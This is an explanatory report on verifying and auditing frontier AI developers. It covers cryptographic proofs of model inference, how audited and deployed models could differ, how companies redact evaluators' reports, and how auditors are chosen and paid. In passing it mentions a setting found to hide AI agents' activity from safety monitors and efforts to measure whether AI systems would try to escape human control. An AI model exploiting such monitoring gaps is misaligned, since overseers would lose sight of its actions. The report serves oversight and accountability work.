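1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts a text or how differently it treats two groups, and the range of scores that will pass. The company turns the measure and the model's architecture into a fixed set of equations.
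2. The company commits to its weights by sending the auditor a kind of digital sealed envelope. The commitment reveals nothing about the weights, but the company can't later open it to show different ones.
3. Only now does the auditor send the test questions.
4. The company runs the model on them and reports the score. It also commits to the results of the calculations in each layer.
5. Working back from the last layer to the first, the company proves that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights.
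6. The auditor accepts if every proof is valid and the score is in the agreed range.

The company cannot adjust the model to suit the questions, because it commits to the weights before it receives the questions.

The auditor can check the proof far faster than the company can produce it because of a property of polynomials. A polynomial in 30 variables, in which no variable has a power above one, can encode a table of about a billion numbers, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. If one number in the table is wrong, the polynomial is different. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at a random point with probability at most 30/p, where p is the number of values each variable can take. In the system that Liang and colleagues use, p is about 2²⁵⁵. Checking one random point therefore exposes a false table almost every time, without the auditor having to read it.

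The company sees the questions in step 3, so the method does not provide mutual privacy. By then the company can no longer change the audited model, but it could train its next model on the questions. The auditor therefore needs new questions for every audit.

### How large a model, and at what cost?

Cryptographic proofs have quickly become practical for much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a single run.

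Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model normally.

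In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a rival system whose proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. On one graphics chip, it proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. But Sable doesn't fully hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model completely, so an audit with 10,000 separate proofs would supply half that number. The system is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

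| System | Largest model tested | Measured proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, added up from separate parts | Yes, by design |
| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | 400.7 billion, about 16 billion used per token | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

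The times are not directly comparable, because the teams used different chips and proved different things. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, on made-up data, and added up the results rather than producing one complete proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. Their figure also leaves out the commitment to the weights, which would take about half an hour at that size but is needed only once for each model.

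FlashProve is fast enough for a real audit that uses multiple-choice questions. Each proof covers one token of output by default, and a multiple-choice answer needs only one. At the measured speed of about 111 tokens a second, one H100 chip would take about 26 hours to process 10,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each. FlashProve can also check every token of a longer reply, but the test is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top-ranked one.

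Researchers have also tried to save work by having the company prove the calculation for only a sample of the model's layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports applying this method to a 70-billion-parameter model in a single run. If a company tampers with one of 80 layers and the auditor checks eight at random, the auditor has a 10% chance of catching it on one answer. Over 30 answers, the chance rises to 96% if the company cheats on all of them and the samples are independent.

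*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* goes further, with a method that checks a path through individual neurons. Committing to the whole calculation takes about 6 milliseconds for the 7-billion-parameter model, and checking the proof takes 12 milliseconds. But the proof has to include some of the model's weights, so the method is a poor choice when the weights must stay secret.

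### What remains unproved

An enclave or a cryptographic proof can establish that a particular model got a particular score, but not that the auditor asked good questions. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a wider guarantee of a model's safety or origin. Evaluators who interview staff or follow up a suspicious document can't turn that work into a proof, so they still depend on contracts, secure rooms and logs to protect secrets.

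Proving how a company trained its model is much harder than proving what the model does. Kaizen, an earlier system that Liang and colleagues cite, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and frontier models are thousands of times larger.

The software may also contain mistakes that let a false proof through. The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that its protocol is sound. According to Solberg, the team tested the programs that carry out the protocol but did not prove them correct.

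Sable and FlashProve also prove things about a slightly altered model. Ordinary chips round numbers in ways that vary from run to run, so these systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version disagreed with its original on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The effect on exam-style tests can be small. On a broad test of knowledge, Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals. But if customers use the ordinary version, the proof doesn't cover the exact model they are using.

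The audited model may also differ from the one customers use. A company could commit to a cautious model, pass the test and then sell a different one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary label that identifies it without revealing anything about its design. This would make results easier to compare, but a dishonest company could put the same label on two models.

Proofs of individual responses offer a stronger check. The company would serve the whole-number version to its customers and publish one commitment to it. An auditor would pick past answers at random and ask the company to prove that each came from that model. If 1% of answers came from another model, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one such answer. At 95 times the computing of an ordinary answer, 300 proofs would take as much computing as 28,500 answers, which is less than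 3% of the amount needed to serve a million.

The answers would have to come from real customers, because a company that recognised the auditor's account could always use the audited model to answer it. Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't check the random choice among likely words that chatbots normally make, and that a reply someone has cut short still passes as complete. Filters and search tools outside the model would need separate checks.

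## Who decides what auditors may publish

A cryptographic proof can release a score and nothing else, but METR's researchers had to describe Anthropic's internal data in words, some of which Anthropic could remove before publication. They studied the data for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. In September, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Both companies have since agreed to let experienced evaluators publish unwelcome conclusions, but they have kept considerable control over the evidence.

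### From draft to release

A company's influence over a report begins with the contract, which determines which models, records and people the evaluator has access to. The contract can also limit what the evaluator may publish. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research may publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said. The rule prevents some errors, since engineers misremember things, but it also gives OpenAI the most control over events that left no record.

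Staff may fear losing their jobs if they talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three researchers over an accusation that they had shared confidential information with METR. Outsiders can't judge the case from the accusation alone, because the same document can be both a trade secret and evidence about safety. A company can reasonably dismiss people who share its secrets without permission. But if employees can't tell which conversations are allowed, careful ones will say little, and evaluators will lose much of the benefit of working alongside them. A contract could reduce this problem by stating that staff may answer an evaluator's questions and that the evaluator must keep the answers confidential.

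The company checks the draft for mistakes and secrets. Corrections often improve a report. Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved part of their method after Anthropic commented on their October review of its risk report, without changing any conclusions. An evaluator can also soften a criticism at this stage, and readers see only the final version. AI evaluators could print the company's comments with their reports, as the US Government Accountability Office normally does when it audits federal agencies.

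The company then decides what to cut, and much depends on whether evidence is published by default. For its pilot study of four developers in early 2026, METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then approved the non-public evidence that could appear in public, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Under that procedure, evidence is withheld unless the company approves it. If the company instead had a right to redact, a busy or nervous legal department would probably let more through, because evidence would be published unless someone objected. The pilot still seems to have lost little. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, no company had removed anything important to the conclusions.

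OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness the company hasn't fixed. For example, METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring in March found a setting that could hide agents' activity from the monitors, and an attacker would have learned from an early report what to change. Delay does more harm to an assessment of current risk. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI lasts four months, and if its reports came out three months late, they might describe models that OpenAI had already replaced. Review can be quick even when the material is sensitive. METR's access to Anthropic's data for its assessment of AI research ended on October 29, and METR published on November 5.

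### The terms in late 2026

Anthropic's terms vary with the evaluator and have changed quickly. When Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to review the August risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it did neither. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under the arrangement announced on October 15, the six METR employees inside the company can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions of sensitive material.

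Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). OpenAI said it does not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large.

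| Evaluator | Company | Can the company block the report? | What can it cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October review of the August risk report | Anthropic | Yes | Any part |
| METR, November assessment of AI research | Anthropic | METR could freely share its main conclusions | Any non-public information |
| METR's team inside the company | Anthropic | No | Narrow passages of sensitive material |
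| Newer firms | Anthropic | Yes, by refusing approval | Approval covers the whole report |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | No approval of whole reports, but OpenAI can ask for delay | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

The strictest terms in the table led to no cuts, while redactions removed most of METR's best evidence from the November assessment, even though METR could state its main conclusions freely. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues had read only a risk report, while the November team had seen data from inside the training process. Evaluators with deeper access have more material that a company might redact, so the formal terms are a poor guide to how much the public will learn. A veto may also have an effect without being used, because evaluators who know about it can leave out sentences they expect the company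 to reject.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for checking a newcomer's work, since a firm that misunderstands a monitoring system could publish an alarming mistake. But Anthropic could respond to such a mistake by publishing a reply. If a company has a right of approval, readers can't tell what they are missing. Suppose ten firms complete audits, four of the audits are critical, and the company blocks two of those. Readers will see eight reports and think that a quarter of the audits were critical instead of 40%, even if every published report is accurate. A public list of all the audits a company has started would show which reports were missing and reveal few of its secrets.

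### The argument behind the promises

Anthropic and OpenAI reached these terms after difficult negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. According to Stan's summary, the companies insisted on strict control until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that demand. Anthropic objected that this account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. A week later, it announced that METR's team could publish without a veto, which suggests that it had either softened its position or never been as strict with METR.

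Reuters also saw a contract that, Stan writes, says the laboratories already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. That would be far more permissive than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has announced, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the story. It may be a garbled account of a narrower clause, so without the wording it is not good evidence of the industry's standard terms.

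The companies' other worry was that evaluators working inside one developer would carry its secrets to another. One of Reuters' sources described two ideas under discussion. Company employees could observe the evaluators at work, and evaluators placed at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time.

Company observers would prevent only some leaks. They might notice an evaluator photographing a screen, but they can't tell what the evaluator remembers, and activity logs can already catch most file copying. Observers would also learn the evaluator's questions and could pass them on to the team under investigation. Employees may be less frank about a failed safeguard when a colleague from management is in the room. If a company insists on observers, it should at least let evaluators hold some interviews without them.

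Barring individual evaluators from working at two companies deals more directly with the secrets they remember, but it would also need a waiting period to stop them from moving to a rival the day after leaving. Barring whole organisations would have much greater drawbacks, because few groups have the necessary skills and somebody has to compare one developer's safeguards with another's. Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to have barred whole organisations, since METR signed its agreement with OpenAI in November while it had a team inside Anthropic.

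AI companies and evaluators would disagree about what to publish even if the evaluators were perfectly discreet. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that material companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The two overlapped extensively in METR's November assessment.

### Reading a redacted report

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR used private data and interviews with roughly 15 employees to conclude that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

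METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts, and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing, because readers know where the argument has gaps. But METR said some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

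Readers can still examine the calculation based on benchmark scores, which gives a wide range of 1.1 to 2.9, and dispute METR's assumptions. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. On this evidence alone, some acceleration looks likely, but a doubling is only one of several plausible estimates.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as implying that METR has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to publish. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR's description of the missing evidence as its most informative supports that reading. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together, so there is little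 reason to think that any single piece of it would settle the matter.

The redactions matter more for the forecast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. The finding may be right, but readers can't check whether METR overlooked a shortage of chips or gave too little weight to slow experiments.

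How much that authority should count depends on how reliable the reader thinks METR is. Suppose a reader of the public evidence thinks there is a 60% chance that the speed-up is at least 1.5 times, and METR, having seen all the evidence, reports that it is. If the reader expects METR to report this 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the probability rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.08), or 87%. If the reader thinks METR is easily impressed and would report it 60% of the time when it is false, the probability rises only to 69%. Unless two such readers can see the evidence themselves, they can argue only about how far to trust METR, not about the data.

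Despite the cuts, METR could tell the public that Anthropic's August report expressed more confidence that the speed-up was below a factor of two than Anthropic had in private. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. In Anthropic's defence, it thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. A company has a reason to word its public statements carefully if an evaluator can compare them with its private ones and publish the difference.

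### Reasons to withhold

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold a working method for defeating a safeguard, because readers can learn that the safeguard is weak without seeing the method. It is a weaker reason to withhold a chart of how fast a company's models are improving.

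The reason Anthropic gave for the November redactions is harder to classify. If other developers learned how Anthropic had sped up its research, they might speed up theirs, and Amodei has argued that the industry should slow down. Anthropic could therefore have made these cuts to follow a sincere safety policy, to stay ahead of competitors, or both. An outsider can't tell which from the redacted text.

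The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which belongs to an international network of government testing bodies. By default, evaluators should be as transparent as possible. They should disclose a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest. They may withhold dangerous test material, details of successful attacks, and questions that developers could use in training. The guidance suggests that evaluators may have to withhold much of a question set, because developers can generate similar questions from the part they have seen.

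That list doesn't include commercial secrets. The guidance is mainly about designing tests, so the omission doesn't prove that it was meant to rule out every trade-secret claim. Still, a company can't use the guidance to justify cutting evidence for commercial reasons. Under the guidance, evaluators should also replace what they withhold with something useful, such as an account of how they built a dangerous dataset, perhaps with harmless invented examples.

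Disclosure rules might also encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, as METR acknowledges in a paper summarised in PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. A company that must publish whatever an investigation finds can choose not to investigate. This is a serious problem while access is voluntary, and it is partly why Mowshowitz, who wanted fewer cuts in November, accepted them in order to get a report at all. The objection would be weaker if a law required the investigation.

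### Reasons to publish

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, makes the fullest argument for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are mostly too vague for an auditor to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore argues that evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

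Cotra expects AI companies to be among the main beneficiaries of publication. Social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so their researchers learn about one another's safety work largely from public papers and reports. These are often too vague for another company to copy the methods they describe. Publication would also let scientists outside the industry help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less from fast development than people inside it, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed. A company would also find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator if other scientists could see how the evaluator reached its verdict.

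The benefit to competitors is in tension with Anthropic's reason for redacting. Publishing a better way to monitor AI agents would make rival companies safer, but a better training method would help them develop AI faster. Evaluators could often separate the two kinds of information, but the November assessment was about how AI speeds up AI research, so nearly all its best evidence would help rivals go faster. Cotra's argument applies more easily to reports on monitoring, incidents and misbehaviour.

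The report on the Hugging Face break-in is Cotra's example of what evaluators can achieve. It left out METR's prompts and code, but Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as its investigators. Anyone wanting to rerun the analysis would disagree, because AI agents did much of the work and small changes to a prompt can change what agents find. Such prompts seem worth publishing unless they reveal a company's secrets.

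### Settling what to cut

The easiest improvement is to mark every cut and give the reason for it. Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of this affected the conclusions. A standard label could show whether a passage was cut to protect a trade secret, prevent misuse or keep a test usable, and which findings relied on it. Readers could then check whether a company that cited misuse was mostly protecting its business.

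An evaluator can often publish a less revealing version of confidential information instead of deleting it. A company that won't reveal how much computing power it has might allow a chart that sets the first month at 100 and shows later months relative to it. Competitors would learn how fast the company's computing power grew but not how much it has, and readers could judge whether the extra computing power explained faster progress.

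Some evidence will be too sensitive even in that form, but a regulator could receive it in a full, confidential report. The Canadian guidance supports separate versions for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the whole November assessment. Officials could act on evidence that the public never saw, but they would have to protect it, and an agency with a habit of secrecy might tell the public nothing. A better rule would require the agency to state publicly whether the full evidence supported the published conclusions.

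A regulator is not well placed to settle every dispute over a paragraph, and neither the company nor the evaluator is neutral. A third party has already reviewed redactions to a company's own report. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received Anthropic's unredacted text and described the redactions made for the public version. However, checking marked passages can't reveal everything a company has left out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not judge whether it was appropriate for Anthropic to omit non-public evidence.

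Somebody other than METR would have to rule on cuts to METR's own reports, such as a retired judge advised by an engineer with no stake in any developer. The company would have to explain what harm each passage could do, and the evaluator would explain which conclusion needed it. At half an hour each, 50 disputed passages would take 25 hours, so a two-week deadline is realistic. If the deadline passed without a ruling, the report would include ordinary commercial details but not instructions for an attack. The company would have to agree to these rules before the evaluator started work, because it would have little reason to accept them after reading a critical draft.

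## Who chooses, pays and licenses auditors

Redaction rules protect a report that already exists, but a company that dislikes the report can hire a different auditor the next year, and auditors know this when they write. If a firm makes a profit of $200,000 on each annual audit of a developer and hopes to keep the client for five more years, a harsh verdict puts $1 million in future profit at risk, even when this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. The firm can protect that money without lying, by giving the company the benefit of the doubt on close questions or leaving an awkward lead for next year.

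*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that Enron's auditor, with millions in consulting fees at stake, ignored signs of fraud. It also lists less obvious ties. An assessor may depend on one AI company for most of its work, hope for a job there, or employ people who still own shares from an earlier job there and can't yet sell them.

Competition can lower standards even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer's safeguards are inadequate and each of five auditors has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing them. If a regulator picks one auditor at random, the developer has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can sound out all five and hire the most favourable, its chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Several auditors find more faults than one when all of them report, but here the developer needs only one to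 approve. Over time, clients move from strict auditors to lenient ones.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that different rules can help comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, selected at random.

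The selected plants no longer had any say over who audited them. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians went back to some of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings sat just below the legal limit, as if auditors had chosen a number that would pass. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in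 2015.

The researchers introduced the changes largely together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The fixed fee was also generous by local standards, which made it easier for auditors to do the work properly.

The warning about auditors paid by the companies they audit probably applies at least as strongly to AI. Auditors skewed particulate readings even though these are numbers from an instrument. A judgement about whether a company's monitoring is adequate is easier to skew and harder to disprove.

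Repeat checks would work for some parts of an AI audit. If an auditor reports that a chatbot failed 10% of 500 test questions, a second team can test the same version on a fresh sample of 500. The two failure rates would rarely differ by more than about four percentage points by chance, so a larger gap would need an explanation. Interviews and safety arguments are harder to check this way, because two honest teams can read the same evidence and disagree. A regulator who punished every disagreement would encourage auditors to copy one another.

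Random assignment is also less useful for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and few organisations can audit them in depth, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants. If only three auditors qualify, a company can guess which one it will get, and each new assignment gives another organisation access to its secrets. Central payment is the easiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy, since it works with any number of auditors and doesn't require an agreed way of measuring safety.

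### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires audits of some AI hiring tools but leaves the choice and payment of auditors to the market. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results. The auditor needs no licence. It can't have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker, but it can accept a fee from either.

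The main result is each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although the employer may be sued under other laws.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of covered tools so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and software makers, and people in the trade disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes a search of 391 employers' websites that found only 18 audit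 reports. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and outsiders can't see how they decided, so the missing reports don't prove that the other 373 broke it.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that readers of the published reports often can't tell whether a tool discriminates, because of the figures the reports must include and the gaps in the data behind them. Many applicants don't state their race or sex. The city's rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers, which can hide a problem at one of them. If the impact ratio for women is 0.95 at nine employers and 0.5 at a tenth of the same size, the combined figure is about 0.9.

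Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. New York shows what can happen when a law creates demand for audits without settling who may perform them, what data auditors must see, or who checks the results.

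### A market of licensed verifiers

Governments could license auditors. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments make the political choices and private regulators do the technical work. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators. A private regulator for banks might build software that continuously samples each bank's transactions. It could also work in several countries, with a licence from each.

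Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures lack the knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, and that the industry bodies that write standards aren't accountable to voters. In theory, their proposal addresses both problems. Both had ties to the industry when they made it, Hadfield to OpenAI and Clark to Anthropic.

Recent bills call the private regulators independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for them, wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects competition to improve quality because no developer wants an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer can also avoid an IVO because it is strict. King's stronger argument is that an IVO that does biased or shoddy work can lose its licence and therefore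 all its clients.

The threat works only if the government can recognise bad work. It can judge verifiers by outcomes when failures are common, as with card fraud, but catastrophes are too rare for that. If a developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year under a lax verifier and a 0.1% chance under a rigorous one, the lax verifier still has a 95% chance of a clean record after five years. The licensing agency would have to examine the verifiers' work directly, much as the technicians in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

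AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under the leading IVO proposals, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Licensing can exclude the worst auditors, but it doesn't stop companies from choosing the most lenient one left. A government could combine licensing with central payment or central assignment of auditors. Anthropic says it would prefer central payment to paying Accenture itself.

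### Why bounties can backfire

In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) used game theory and found that a government can destroy the market for good audits by rewarding auditors for every fault they catch. A government might offer such rewards if it distrusts auditors who are paid by their clients.

Their model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor either pays for high-quality methods or does cheap audits that detect nothing. Companies see this choice before they decide how to behave. Some are always safe, some are never safe, and some are safe only when they face a good auditor. Over time, auditors and companies copy the strategies with the highest payoffs.

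A bounty for catching unsafe companies pays nothing for deterrence, which is the most valuable thing a good auditor provides. In a hypothetical example, a good audit costs $1 million and has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and the government pays $3 million for each catch. If companies ignore the auditors, a good auditor earns $1.8 million on average, for a profit of $800,000. If companies behave well whenever a good auditor arrives, the auditor catches nobody and loses $1 million. Good auditors then leave the market or stop investing, and companies can become unsafe again.

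Bova et al. recommend "Vigilant Incentives" instead. The government pays every auditor unless it finds evidence that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Let F be the payment, c the extra cost of a good audit, and q the chance that the government later discovers a missed fault. A good auditor whose client behaves safely earns F − c. A careless auditor whose client is unsafe earns (1 − q)F on average. The good auditor earns more when qF is greater than c. If F is $3 million and c is $1 million, the government must discover more than a third of missed faults or raise the payment.

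That is demanding, and Bova et al. acknowledge that their scheme requires a government with a strong capacity to monitor the AI market. The incentives also worked less well when the model included only about ten companies, which is closer to the real number of frontier developers. Stronger auditing also sometimes slowed companies whose products posed little risk. A government can't use the model to decide how large the payments should be, but the warning about bounties is convincing because the mechanism is so simple. The second-year bonus in Gujarat avoided the problem by rewarding auditors for accurate readings, whether or not the plant had broken the limit.

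### A common fund or an oversight board

Koivula and Tlaie would have AI companies pay into a fund that selects and pays the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for the leading companies in 2025. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level costs $1 million or more, so even the smallest of these contributions could pay for several. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and move assessors to a different company after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would be penalized.

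The fund would break the direct link between a company and its assessor, but the companies would still supply most of the money. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, should start it. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes its assessments can stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent that. If a single fund gave most of its contracts to assessors who use the same methods, they could all miss the same problems.

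An oversight board like the one that inspects US financial auditors would still let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. The law that created that board also required a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, to hire a listed company's auditor, and barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. AI companies could adopt both rules without waiting for a board, though directors also have reasons to want a favourable report.

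### Making insurers responsible

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. The insurer would have to pay if a model caused harm, so it would have a financial stake in assessing the risk accurately. A careless inspection would save the insurer a little money but could cost it far more in claims.

Inspection and insurance have been combined before. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery killed someone in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. According to Koivula and Tlaie, it grew into TÜV, the inspection system that now also covers cars and medical devices. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) notes that car insurers give safety advice and offer discounts to careful drivers, and that compulsory cover guarantees victims minimum compensation.

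An insurer may invest in safety that its customers neglect. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for protecting them. In a blog post, LawAI explains that an insurer covering the whole street gains from all of that protection, so it has more reason to pay for it. An insurer that covered several AI developers could similarly gain from research that made all their models safer.

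These incentives weaken once the possible harm exceeds the policy's limit. Say an inspection costs $2 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%, which prevents $50 million of expected harm. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the inspection saves the insurer only $500,000 in expected claims, so the insurer won't pay for it. Compulsory insurance is therefore better suited to harms such as fraud or faulty advice than to the catastrophes that worry advocates of frontier auditing.

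Insurers may not want to cover AI either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes this reluctance mainly to a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their customers use, or whether the safety controls customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to demand improvements.

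If no insurer will offer cover, a law requiring it amounts to a ban unless the government insures developers itself. Compulsory insurance would give auditors a client with better motives, but insurers would still need auditors to supply the missing information.

| Design | Who selects the auditor? | Who pays? | Who licenses? | What happens if the auditor fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market or IVOs | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Government | It can lose its licence |
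| Central fund | Fund | Developers, through the fund | Fund at first, later an accreditation body | The fund can stop hiring it |
| Oversight board | Developer | Developer | Board | The board can discipline or bar it |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Insurer, out of premiums | No separate licence needed | The insurer pays larger claims |

### The FRONTIER Act

No US federal law required third-party audits of frontier developers in December 2026. The leading proposal was the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), members of both parties introduced it on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

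The bill has two levels of audit. It defines a "large" developer as one that has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Such a developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor's pay couldn't depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free use of a company's models, which METR accepts, would count.

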